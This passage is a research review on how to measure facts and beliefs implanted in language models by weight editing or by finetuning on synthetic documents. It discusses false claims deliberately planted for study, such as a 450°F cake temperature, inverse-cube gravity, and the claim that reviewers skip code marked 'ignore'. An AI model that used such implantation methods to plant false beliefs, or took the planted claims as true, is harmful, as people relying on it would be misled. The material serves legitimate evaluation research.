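Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this score for CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false facts. They chose falsehoods that start out less probable than the truth, so an edit has to reverse an existing preference. Their main score, efficacy, is the share of edits after which

P(new answer) > P(old answer).

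Suppose an edit raises the probability of 450°F from 0.1% to 2% and lowers that of 350°F from 5% to 1%. The other 97% goes to continuations such as "a matter of debate" or "printed on the packet". The edit counts as a full success because 450°F is now likelier than 350°F, but the model would continue with 450°F about twice in 100 tries. In the choice model, F is 2, T is 1 and O is 97. Discarding O raises the score for 450°F from 2% to 67%, and recording only the likelier answer raises it to 100%. However, the prompt doesn't include the two answers, so this test can't cue 350°F as a multiple-choice question might.

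Meng and colleagues also report the new answer's average lead over the old one, which would be 1 point in the cake example. For ROME, their own method, which changes one weight matrix, the average lead on the edited sentence was 98 points in the small model GPT-2 XL, so the model would nearly always have written the new answer there. Edits made with MEND, an older method, were weaker. The new answer was ahead on 65% of reworded prompts, but its average lead was only 12 points.

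The reworded prompts, two per fact, give the paraphrase score. The neighbourhood score comes from ten more prompts per fact about related subjects for which the old answer is true and should stay more probable than the new one. For the cake edit, one might be about banana bread, which also bakes at 350°F. These prompts catch edits that also change the model's answers about related subjects. Ordinary finetuning of the model GPT-J scored 100% on efficacy and 97% on paraphrases but only 10% on neighbours. Meng and colleagues combine the three scores with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. Here it was 26%.

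They also let the model write freely from three prompts about each subject, then measure how repetitive the text is and how closely its vocabulary matches reference texts about subjects for which the new answer is true. Neither measure shows whether the text states the new fact. Fifteen volunteers assessed this more directly by comparing texts from models edited with ROME and with a restrained form of finetuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact. The two methods had nearly equal efficacy scores (100% for ROME and 99% for finetuning), but their paraphrase scores differed widely (96% and 49%).

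### The same edits, ranked and written

Comparing probabilities inflates the result more when the edit is weaker. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored the same edits both by comparing probabilities and by requiring an exact match with the new answer. With MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once, the two scores on CounterFact were 99.6% and 98.2% in Llama 3 8B. On Wiki-Counterfact, another set of false facts, they were 90.1% and 58.0% in Qwen2.5 7B. EMMET, a weaker method, scored 62.6% and 10.8% in the same test.

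Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, found a result similar to the invented cake example. They finetuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on legal text in which they had replaced quantities, such as a number in a statute. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the original and replacement numbers, and also had it continue the same prompts, always taking the most likely next token.

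| Training | New number more probable than old | Text contains new number | Text contains old number | Text contains neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 91% | 5% | 10% | 86% |
| Heimann and Jacob's best method | 95% | 20% | 4% | 77% |

After ordinary finetuning, the new number was more probable than the old one in nine items out of ten, but the model still wrote the old number twice as often. The old number remained more probable in about 9% of items, close to the share of generated texts that contained it. Training may therefore have made the new number more probable mainly in items where the model would have written neither. The prompts partly explain the low rates, since the untrained model rarely gave either number within the 60 characters that Heimann and Jacob searched.

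Searching the generated text for both the old and new answers distinguishes an edit that replaced the old answer from one that merely suppressed it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also searches for both, but limits the text to the length of the longer answer. An edited model that began "usually around 450°F" could therefore be cut off before the number.

### Teacher forcing

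Other benchmarks check the words of the answer, but they give the model help that no user would give it. Under teacher forcing, researchers supply the correct earlier tokens of the answer before the model predicts each new one. If the target answer is y₁ … yₙ, the usual score is the share of positions j where yⱼ is the model's most likely next token given the question and y₁ … yⱼ₋₁.

Suppose the target is "450 degrees Fahrenheit", with each word as one token, and the edited model would answer "180 degrees Celsius", which is about 350°F. Its first prediction, "180", is wrong. The researchers then supply "450", and the model correctly predicts "degrees". Given "450 degrees", it predicts "Fahrenheit", because people rarely bake at 450 degrees Celsius. The model gets two of the three tokens right, so it scores 67% even though the edit failed.

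Teacher forcing also hides how errors build up. A model that predicts each token correctly 95% of the time, given the correct earlier tokens, scores 95%. If its errors are independent, it will write a whole five-token answer correctly only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

The method is popular partly because it takes little compute. A single pass through the model scores every token of the answer, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) timed it at three seconds, compared with nearly two minutes for generating text and an estimated 11 hours for a judge model to judge the answers one at a time.

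Teacher forcing can overstate an edited model's final score while understating how much the score rose. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the unedited Llama 3 8B scored 46% under teacher forcing, but its unaided output exactly matched the target answer only 18% of the time. After editing with AlphaEdit, the scores were 96% and 78%. Teacher forcing therefore overstated the final score by 18 points but understated the gain, at 50 points instead of 60. With another method, UltraEdit, it slightly overstated the gain (44 points instead of 40).

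The same shortcut can affect training. Many methods insert facts by training the model to predict a whole passage, and the model sees the correct earlier words at every step. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that these words can make a new fact look like a plausible continuation before the model has learned it. Without that context, edited models struggle to recall the fact, particularly if it came late in the passage.

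### From 96% to 39%

The most thorough comparison of these scores with ordinary question answering is in *The Mirage of Model Editing* by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025). They built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three question-answering datasets, and edited the correct answers into models that had got the questions wrong. They tested six methods on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, leaving out one combination of method and model that didn't work. They also used 10,000 facts each from CounterFact and ZsRE, an older question-answering benchmark. Every edit started from a fresh copy of the model.

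Two evaluations scored each edit. The editing evaluation gave the model only the question, used teacher forcing, cut the answer off at the target's length, and counted matching tokens. The real-world evaluation added task instructions, let the model write until it stopped naturally, and had a judge model mark the answer right or wrong.

On QAEdit, the average success rate was 95.6% under the editing evaluation and 38.9% under the real-world one. (The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is for Llama 2 alone.) Success rates also dropped on the older benchmarks, to 43.8% on ZsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact, so QAEdit's harder questions explain only a small part of the drop. The unedited models had failed every QAEdit question, so editing raised the real-world success rate by roughly 38.9 points. But an unedited model scores above zero under the editing evaluation's teacher forcing, so the gains under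 the two evaluations probably differ by less than 57 points.

To find the causes, Yang and colleagues changed one condition at a time for five of the methods, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. Putting their results in order shows how the score falls as each row adds one more realistic condition:

| Condition added | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (editing evaluation) | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 91% |
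| Task instructions before the question | 94% | 93% | 91% | 41% | 84% |
| No teacher forcing | 80% | 85% | 79% | 4% | 59% |
| Judge model instead of matching tokens | 75% | 78% | 70% | 0% | 48% |
| Natural stopping point | 53% | 56% | 53% | 0% | 11% |

Yang and colleagues blame teacher forcing and the cut-off most. When the changes are made in this order, letting the model write to its natural end lowers scores more than removing teacher forcing for every method but GRACE. GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, had already failed when the wording around the question changed. With the other methods, the answer often began correctly and then went wrong. One model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly answered a question about April Fools' Day with April 1st, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

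The last row is probably too strict for measuring implanted beliefs. A cake model that writes "450°F 450°F 450°F" fails to stop, but it has given the implanted answer. Gu and colleagues, following Yang and colleagues, used a judge prompt that marks such repetition as incorrect. A researcher measuring belief would want to record the first answer and, separately, whether the later text contradicts it.

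Making 1,000 edits one after another brought the average real-world success rate down to 9.3%. Much of this drop came from damage to the model, because the teacher-forced scores also collapsed for several methods. The size of the drop also depends heavily on the editing procedure. When Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, with steps to protect earlier edits, most methods still gave an exact match for over 90% of CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B.

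Since then, some researchers have changed their tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses unaided writing as a core measure, citing Yang and colleagues. *KLOD* (2026), named after its editing method, also tests unaided writing, after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. In four of the settings it compares, the model's answers exactly matched the target for at least 99.6% of the edited prompts, but for only 48% to 62% of reworded ones. Recent methods can thus make a model write a short new answer unaided, at least to the prompt used in training.

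### Consequences of the edited fact

A model that has accepted a new fact should also change its answers to questions that depend on it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests this with RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother. The model should then name Prince as the brother's sibling, and include the brother's profession when asked about the professions of Prince's siblings. It should also name the brother when a question about siblings uses Prince's full name or calls him "the founder of Paisley Park Records". Two further checks test whether the model still names Prince's other siblings and still gives the right answer on unrelated facts, such as who his mother is.

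Three popular methods changed the edited fact itself well but did poorly on most of these tests. Larger models did better. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the weight edits, so at least part of the failure comes from how the methods store the fact, not from the models' inability to draw the conclusions.

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests longer chains of facts. In a cake version, the model might be told that a loaf bakes 50 degrees cooler than a cake and asked for the loaf's temperature. If the edit set the cake's temperature to 450°F, the answer should be 400°F. On a set of real changes, such as new heads of state, GPT-J recalled the edited facts almost perfectly after every editing method except finetuning. On questions that combined an edited fact with others, the edited models did much worse than the model had before editing. They did much better when asked to write out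 their steps, and worse as more edits were added.

A wrong answer to a multi-hop question doesn't show which step failed. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question separately. If a model gets the edited fact right 95% of the time and the unedited fact right 90% of the time, it should get about 86% of the combined questions right, assuming its errors are independent. A much lower score would mean that it has both facts but doesn't combine them.

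All of these tests need only short answers. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) scores whole paragraphs because the standard measures cover only the next few tokens after a short prompt. A paragraph can reveal contradictions, such as a recipe that sets the oven to 450°F in the first line and tells the reader to check that it has reached 350°F in the fourth.

### Negated sentences and true-or-false questions

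Liu and colleagues suspected that an edit may only link a subject to a word. They tested nine editing methods on four datasets by adding "not" to the prompt. If an edit teaches a model that the French actress Danielle Darrieux is a native speaker of English, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On CounterFact, Llama 3 8B edited with MEMIT still gave the new answer to 69% of negated prompts.

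That result needs a baseline, which their tables lack. "Her mother language is not English" is a natural sentence, and an unedited model that believed the answer was French might write it too. Liu and colleagues' reverse experiment is more convincing. They edited in the negated fact, that Darrieux's language is *not* English, and then used the ordinary prompt. On CounterFact, MEMIT models gave the negated answer 82% of the time. The edit had apparently linked "English" to the subject without the negation.

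The paper's claim that every method collapsed on every dataset goes further than its results support. On Wiki-Counterfact, edited Llama models gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts, compared with 65% to 78% of ordinary ones. Edits to the negated fact still backfired there in 34% to 56% of cases.

They also turned each new fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true or false, leaving out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit. For MEMIT on CounterFact, 98% of Llama 3 8B's written answers matched the new fact, but it called only 65% of the statements true. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 93% and 37%. This explicit forced choice gave a much lower score than reading the text, while comparing two probabilities, which is an implicit forced choice, gave a higher one. An edit that makes "English" likely after "Darrieux" raises the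 score when "English" is the answer, but has little effect when the answer has to be "True".

Listing the old answer as an option can also lower the score. Gu and colleagues used three methods to edit 1,000 ZsRE facts into Llama 3 8B, then asked the model to choose between its old answer and the new one.

| Method | Writes the new answer | Picks the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18% | 34% |
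| AlphaEdit | 78% | 79% |
| RLEdit | 73% | 42% |
| UltraEdit | 59% | 37% |

For RLEdit, the change was 54 points in written answers and 8 points in multiple choice. Gu and colleagues call this "surface compliance" and conclude that the model only imitates the new answer. The choice model allows a milder interpretation, that the edit made the new answer easy to write but the listed options cued the old one. The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper's text ranks RLEdit and UltraEdit below the unedited model while its table does not, and some results cover only a subset of the edits. AlphaEdit held up much better in multiple choice, but it also disturbed unrelated knowledge the most.

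### When the written answer misses the edit

Heimann and Jacob's results show that an edit can change a model's preference between two answers long before the model writes the new one. A test of generated text would miss most of that change. Gu and colleagues call an edit a "surface failure" when the model picks the new answer from a list of options but doesn't write it. Some of these failures are only due to wording. When a judge model replaced exact matching, AlphaEdit's score rose from 78% to 84%, and the unedited model's from 18% to 34%.

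In Liu and colleagues' tables, Qwen2.5 7B edited with EMMET on MQuAKE gave the new answer in only 38% of its completions but called 74% of the new statements true. No other method got above 17% on that true-or-false test. The model may recognise new facts that it can't produce, or the edits may just have made it more likely to answer "True".

### What a narrow edit needs to change

One reasonable defence of the simpler scores is that a narrow edit need only change a narrow answer. Meng and colleagues say they intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to train large models. They also warn that its edits work in one direction. Changing a model's answer about where the Space Needle is does not change its answer about which landmark Seattle is famous for, so changing both takes two edits. If an edit is only meant to change one answer, failing a ripple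 test doesn't count against it. A developer who wants to correct one wrong answer may even prefer an edit that leaves everything else alone, which the neighbourhood score rewards.

It is also hard to say how far a change should spread. Cohen and colleagues note that moving Rome to France would change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome, and they test only facts within two steps of the edit. Facts learned in ordinary training don't spread perfectly either. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 had more trouble recalling facts in reverse. A fair ripple test would compare an edited fact with one the model learned normally, rather than with perfect consistency.

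But the defence doesn't help an edit that leaves the new answer at 2% probability, because the one answer that the edit was supposed to change hasn't changed. It is also weak for the reworded prompts in *KLOD*, which ask for the same fact. And researchers who want a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F need much more than a narrow edit, since they can't predict which questions about cakes will come up.

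## Both formats side by side after training on synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) aims to change a model's answers in many contexts, including ones the researchers didn't plan for, so results from the two question formats can differ more than they could after a narrow edit. Two papers test the same SDF models with both multiple-choice and free-form questions about the same implanted claims. The papers share two authors and much of their method.

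### Twelve claims and four tests

Wang and colleagues made the first direct comparison, in April 2025. They implanted 12 false claims, of which four were about events after the knowledge cutoff, four were about events before it, and four were egregious. One post-cutoff claim was that President Trump had announced a $5 billion AI project called Gateway (the real project was the $500 billion Stargate). One pre-cutoff claim was that a Delaware judge had upheld Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package (the judge struck it down). The egregious claims were the cake tips, inverse-cube gravity, arithmetic that varies from place to place, and the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024.

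They ran four tests (MCQ Knowledge, MCQ Distinguish, Open-Ended Belief and Context Comparison) on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and R1 Distill 70B, before and after training. The GPT-4o-mini results are weaker evidence because that model lost much of its general ability, probably because of how they had to train it through OpenAI's finetuning service.

In every category, the trained models chose the implanted claim more often than the unedited ones on both multiple-choice tests, and their free-form answers also tended to fit it. They were much better at spotting the truth in Context Comparison, the strictest of the four tests. Its scores for the implanted claims were highest for events after the cutoff, lower for events before it, and lowest for egregious claims. A model with the false universe context in its system prompt matched or beat SDF on the plausible claims but did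 much worse on the implausible ones.

With four claims in a category, one unusual claim can move the average by up to 25 points. The dwarf planet claim may be unusual because a new dwarf planet contradicts far less of a model's training data than a new law of gravity does.

### Short options and full accounts

Slocum and colleagues repeated the comparison in October 2025 with their 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B. They describe the results for Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish as similar. On Context Comparison, neither SDF nor prompting produced much belief in the egregious claims, even though the researchers had picked each system prompt for its score on that test.

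This is the most direct evidence on whether multiple choice mismeasures an implanted belief. In this model, a plain two-option question and a free-form question gave about the same result. Context Comparison also makes the model choose, in its case between two accounts, but its result on egregious claims was very different. So the large gap can't come simply from choosing an answer instead of writing one.

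Context Comparison differs from a two-option question in at least three ways:

- It shows the model several paragraphs about each version, not a few words.
- It asks which version is true, where a two-option question just asks for the oven temperature.
- It lets the model reason before it answers.

Slocum and colleagues varied only the amount of reasoning in Qwen3-32B. More reasoning did little to reduce belief on Context Comparison, which suggests that the long accounts or the direct question about truth matter more. Neither paper separates these two factors. Researchers could do so by asking which of two short options is true, or by giving the model the full accounts and asking only for the oven temperature. They could also cut the accounts down to a single detail to check whether the vinegar and frozen butter reveal that the cake story is false.

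Under the choice model, two-option questions should score below free-form answers on egregious claims, because listing 350°F would trigger the language model's earlier knowledge. The similar scores suggest that "350°F" on its own has little of this effect, or that something else offsets it, such as an option that repeats a familiar phrase from the training documents. If the language model had only half learned the claims, the two-option questions should have scored well above the free-form ones, but they did not.

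The agreement between the two formats also depends on how free-form answers are scored. Slocum and colleagues discard ambiguous answers, and under Luce's axiom a two-option question should give the same rate of belief as the answers that remain. If they had counted ambiguous answers as failures to believe, free-form scores could only have gone down, and the two-option scores might have looked inflated.

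The two formats agreed less after direct weight edits. In tests by Gu and colleagues, models edited with RLEdit wrote the new answer in free-form responses far more often than they picked it in multiple-choice questions. SDF may give more consistent results because its documents state a claim in thousands of different ways, but the comparison is rough because the models and facts also differ.

### The inverse-cube gravity case

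Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the pull to a quarter. Under an inverse-cube law, the pull would fall to an eighth. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on this false law. The model used the law to solve a physics problem in Open-Ended Belief but rejected it in Context Comparison.

Slocum and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.3 70B after training it on a story in which Newton published the inverse-cube law in 1687. The model also used the false law in physics problems. But when they asked it to find what was false in a text that relied on the law, it correctly identified the law.

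The model may hold the belief only weakly. If it treated the two laws as about equally likely, it would use the false one in some problems and reject it in some comparisons, so a single example of each could look like a pattern. Sampling many answers would reveal this, because both settings would give mixed results.

Another possibility is that Context Comparison reminds the model of what it learned from textbooks, because it states the inverse-square law and the physics problem doesn't. If so, any mention of the true law should help, even a passing one inside a physics problem.

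The model may instead apply one law or the other depending on the task, using one to solve problems and endorsing the other when asked what is true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that SDF beliefs could still have this problem. It suggests that whether a belief varies with context depends mostly on what the belief is about, not on how the model acquired it. Gravity is a poor choice in this respect because tides, satellites and the length of the year all depend on the real law, so a model that checks has many ways to find the mistake.

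The three explanations predict different results:

| Prompt | Weak belief | Reminder effect | Task-dependent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a problem | Either law | Inverse cube | Inverse cube |
| Solve a problem that mentions the true law in passing | Either law | Inverse square | Inverse cube |
| Find the error in a text that uses the false law | Sometimes finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
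| Choose between accounts of both laws | Either law | Inverse square | Inverse square |

Llama found the error even though the text it read gave only the false law, which favours the explanation that its behaviour depends on the task. Asking a model to find an error implies that there is one, which could lead it to object to a claim it believes. But Slocum and colleagues made the same request about their more plausible claims, and the SDF models typically failed to find the falsehood, so the implication alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model object.

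When Wang and colleagues put the true universe context in the system prompt, their models switched to the true answer on two-option questions with short options, but their free-form answers changed much less. The most likely explanation of the gravity case is that the model's behaviour depends on the task. If so, an average of its physics and comparison scores would not describe its behaviour on either task.

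Something similar may be true of the claim that reviewers skip code under an "ignore" comment. In free-form tests, about 80% of the answers from Slocum and colleagues' Llama model fit this claim, while the model in the earlier paper scored near zero on Context Comparison. The two scores come from different experiments, so the size of the gap is only suggestive.

### More documents

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. For subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff, scores on Open-Ended Belief (free-form answers) and MCQ Distinguish (two-option questions) were both high by 10,000 documents and then leveled off. Further documents kept raising the scores on egregious claims and on Context Comparison, which compares full accounts.

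The tests may still measure the same thing. Suppose that reading both accounts divides the odds of the false claim by 30, and that extra documents raise its free-form odds from 9:1 to 99:1. The free-form score rises from 90% to 99%, a change that is hard to detect with 40 questions. On Context Comparison, the odds rise from 0.3:1 to 3.3:1, and the score rises from 23% to 77%. The documents multiply the odds by 11 on both tests, so a strict test can show progress when an easier one is near its ceiling.

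Repeating a smaller set of documents works for plausible claims but not for egregious ones. When Slocum and colleagues trained for the same length on 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000, the free-form score for the "ignore" comment claim fell from 80% to 50%.

The variety of the training text is harder to detect with direct questions. In another experiment, they kept 40,000 documents but varied the number of distinct prompts that produced them, down to plain paraphrases of the universe context. Scores on direct questions hardly changed, even though the models trained on less varied text were much worse at applying the claim elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also found that training on a million tokens of rephrased universe contexts produced about the same Context Comparison scores as training on a million tokens of documents, possibly because the test shows the model nearly the same text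 it trained on. Context Comparison is therefore a strict test for implausible claims, but models may score well on it even after training on text with little variety.

### Larger models

To test the effect of model size, Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Scores on MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison rose with size, while free-form scores stayed roughly flat because they were already near their ceiling. Wang and colleagues had earlier trained three Claude models, several GPT models and a set of models that differed only in size on the egregious claims. Those models' scores on MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison either rose with capability or stayed flat.

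If free-form answers are the standard, two-option questions probably understate implanted beliefs in small models. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of finetuning data, but larger models may also be better at answering in the required format. For example, a small model with a strong preference for the letter A would score closer to 50% on questions with shuffled options, whatever it believed. Smolin and Wilder's finding that stronger models answer more consistently across formats also fits this explanation. Asking each model two-option questions about ordinary facts that it states correctly in free-form answers would show how much of the rise in scores with model size comes from skill with the format.

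The agreement between formats may also be partly specific to Llama. Slocum and colleagues developed their pipeline by repeatedly testing it on Llama 3 70B, which had the strongest implanted beliefs. Gemma 3, and Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode off, scored up to about 20 points lower on MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison. Free-form scores were near their ceiling in most models, so these two families probably scored lower on the two-option questions than on the free-form ones.

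The researchers also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They used synthetic chats because OpenAI offered no way to train on plain documents. The largest of these models showed the strongest belief, which counts against the idea that capable models resist SDF, though all the models in both papers date from 2025 or earlier.

### Predicting success from the unedited model

How well SDF works on a claim depends partly on how likely the model rated the claim before training. Slocum and colleagues predicted a claim's score after training from the probabilities that the unedited model gave to the two options, with r² near 0.6 for most tests. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which keeps the predictions between 0% and 100%.

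A simple version of the choice model would produce this relationship. Suppose training adds 5 to the log odds of every false claim. A claim that starts at a probability of 1% has log odds of about −4.6, which rise to 0.4, a probability of 60%. A claim that starts at 30% has log odds of about −0.85, which rise to 4.15, or 98%.

An r² of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. With 24 claims, a rough 95% confidence interval for that correlation is 0.54 to 0.90, or 0.29 to 0.81 for r². Some of the relationship may just reflect the difference between egregious claims and the rest. Researchers could test this by checking whether the predictor still works within a category.

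Even so, the result is useful for comparing formats. A forced-choice measurement from before training predicts free-form behaviour after it, so the two formats must have a good deal in common. Researchers can also cheaply run 40 short questions on an unedited model before they pay for the documents, and drop or rewrite any claim that the answers suggest will be very hard to implant.

### Later studies

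Later work has reused these tests more often than it has compared them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* scores SDF models with both MCQ Distinguish and Open-Ended Belief, but the five implanted claims it tests are all among the 24 in Slocum and colleagues' paper, so it can't show whether the agreement holds for new claims. When Slocum and colleagues studied salience in a small Qwen model, they averaged Open-Ended Belief, MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison into one score, so a fall in the average could come from any of the three.

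Sutradhar and Roger trained separate SDF models on 25 new facts, with 10,000 documents for each, to compare with their own method. They measured belief rates by judging free-form answers. They also found that the ordinary SDF models had lost much of the original model's ability to tell real things from unreal ones, a side effect that matters for forced-choice probes. To test this, they asked whether various things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the model's next word. The list included real things, things from well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts, and inventions the model had never seen, such as "orrenite".

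A general loss of this kind could raise a two-option score even if the model doesn't believe the implanted claim. Suppose an unedited model picks the false answer 5% of the time, and SDF leaves it less sure of everything, so that it picks false answers about unrelated subjects 25% of the time. If the trained model picks 450°F 85% of the time, only 60 points of the 80-point increase are specific to cakes. Subtracting the unedited model's score doesn't reveal this, so researchers would also have to ask the trained model about false claims that its documents never mentioned.

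The effect of training also depends on how close a question is to the training material. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports an experiment that trained models on liberal and conservative conversations. Their political answers changed less as questions moved further from the training topics, though the training still affected a separate task about gender bias. If the same happens with implanted facts, a fair comparison of formats needs questions about equally central details. If the two-option question were about the oven temperature and the free-form one about the vinegar, a difference in results could come from the choice of detail rather than the format.

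### Counting facts instead of questions

How similar two formats are also depends on what counts as one observation. Forty questions about cakes aren't 40 independent tests of a format, because they share a universe context, a set of documents and a training run. If that run goes badly, it affects all 40 answers. *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal* (Le-Cascarino), a student project, used 34 questions to follow a belief as training inserted and then reversed it. More questions would measure that belief more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether other beliefs behave the same way.

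Suppose 24 implanted claims average 80% on two-option questions and 75% in free-form answers, with 40 usable answers per claim in each format. For each claim, the researchers subtract the free-form score from the two-option score. The mean difference is 5 points. If the standard deviation of the 24 differences is 15 points, the 95% confidence interval is

5 ± 2.07 × 15/√24 ≈ 5 ± 6.3 points,

where 2.07 is the value from the t distribution for 24 observations. The interval runs from about −1 to 11, so the data fit both no difference and a fairly large one.

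The same numbers give different intervals if the researchers ignore the pairing or count every question separately. The second row below uses an assumed standard deviation of 25 points for scores across claims in each format.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 960 separate questions per format | 1.9 points | 1.3 to 8.7 |
| 24 claims, ignoring the pairing | 7.2 points | −9.5 to 19.5 |
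| 24 claims, paired | 3.1 points | −1.3 to 11.3 |

Treating each question as a separate observation makes a 5-point gap between the formats look firmly established, but only for these 24 claims. Ignoring that each claim is scored in both formats makes the interval too wide, because some claims are hard to implant and score low in both. Subtracting one score from the other for each claim removes that shared difficulty.

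A large gap would be clear even with few claims. If Context Comparison scored 40 points below free-form answers on the nine egregious claims, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would run from about −63 to −17. Showing that two formats agree takes more claims. Even with a standard deviation of 15 points and a measured difference of zero, researchers would need about 37 claims to narrow the interval to 5 points either way.

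An average over all 24 claims can also hide opposite effects. Two-option questions could give scores 10 points lower than free-form answers on the nine egregious claims and 14 points higher on the other 15, and the overall difference would still be 5 points. The choice model makes such a reversal plausible, since listing the true answer as an option should matter most where the language model knew it best. Researchers should therefore publish both scores for every claim so readers can calculate the difference within each category.

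## What reasoning before the answer changes

A model that must reply with a single letter has no chance to check 450°F against the other things it learned about baking. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace can change the answer because each new word depends partly on the words already written. Researchers can also read the trace as evidence of what the model believes, but only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

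### Giving the model longer to think

More reasoning might weaken an implanted belief. Calderon and colleagues found that when frontier models answered without reasoning, they failed to recall roughly 30% of the facts they had encoded. A model trained to believe a false baking temperature for cakes might therefore recall the correct 350°F if it reasons first.

Slocum and colleagues tested this on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. They implanted six claims (two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the knowledge cutoff) and lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways:

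- They told it to think for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps.
- They asked for increasingly long and rigorous analysis from first principles.
- They asked it to think out loud for a set time, from five seconds to a full working day.
- They forced an exact number of reasoning tokens, by cutting off long traces and blocking the token that ends short ones.

Every version also told the model to question how reliable its knowledge was and to look for contradictions. None of the four methods consistently reduced belief on Open-Ended Belief for any of the three categories of claim. Scores on Context Comparison hardly fell either. The researchers limited even a "full working day" of thought to 1,200 tokens, or a couple of pages, because Qwen only repeated itself after that.

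They also checked how often the model changed sides partway through a trace, which happened in 10% of cases or fewer. On egregious claims it mostly switched from false to true, and on more plausible claims from true to false. Reasoning may therefore pull the model towards whichever version fits better with the rest of what it knows, but only weakly. Suppose 80 of 100 traces start out favouring 450°F. If 8 of those switch to 350°F and 2 of the other 20 switch to 450°F, the final score is 74%. With 40 questions, a 6-point drop would be hard to tell from noise.

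Slocum and colleagues suggest that the beliefs may be robust, or that current training may not teach models to use reasoning to question their existing beliefs. They add that this skill may not be much use in most tasks, so future training may not teach it either. To find out, one could repeat the experiment with misconceptions that a model picked up in ordinary training. If longer reasoning doesn't correct those either, the result is more evidence about how models reason than about SDF.

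*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) gives some support to the training-based explanation. It tested how well models keep to correct answers when prompts contain misleading material. Chain-of-thought reasoning sometimes made standard models less accurate, while reflection over several turns helped every model tested, including a reasoning version of Qwen3. A longer single pass may just be a poor way to make a model check its answers.

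Evidence on stronger models is lacking. In 2026, Sutradhar and Roger ran all their belief tests with reasoning on, but they mainly used Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, and didn't vary how long it reasoned. Frontier models can now reason usefully for far more than 1,200 tokens, so the Qwen3-32B result may not hold for them.

### What a single letter would hide

In one published trace about the cake claim, Qwen describes 350°F as common advice but concludes that 450°F is best. Slocum and colleagues note that the model still asserts the false temperature after nearly 1,000 tokens of thinking.

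On a two-option question, the same model would presumably have answered "B", as would a model that had never considered 350°F or one that had guessed which answer the researchers wanted. The trace shows that Qwen still had its original knowledge but had come to regard it as ordinary, inferior practice. It may have learned to do this from the synthetic documents, which present 450°F as what professionals do. Slocum and colleagues say models only occasionally weigh both versions like this, so the trace isn't typical.

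### Edited facts in reasoning models

Facts implanted by direct weight edits seem to survive reasoning less well. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answers without a built-in reasoning stage. The researchers edited ZsRE facts into both models and had a judge model assess their freely written answers. After a long series of AlphaEdit edits, the reasoning model gave the new answer 46% of the time and the ordinary model 69%. On reworded questions, the figures were 35% and 56%.

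Their case studies suggest a reason. The edit could produce the right next token, but the model's reasoning often returned to the outdated fact. Sometimes the model made up a plausible explanation that kept its reasoning coherent. A method that retrieves the new fact and puts it in the prompt scored 90% on the same reasoning model, so reasoning doesn't stop a model from using a new fact in its prompt. But the two models also differ in training, so a cleaner test would compare one edited model with reasoning on and off.

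SDF may hold up better because its documents supply reasons as well as an answer. An edit that makes "450°F" likely after one question gives the model little support for that answer when it starts to reason about crusts and rising times.

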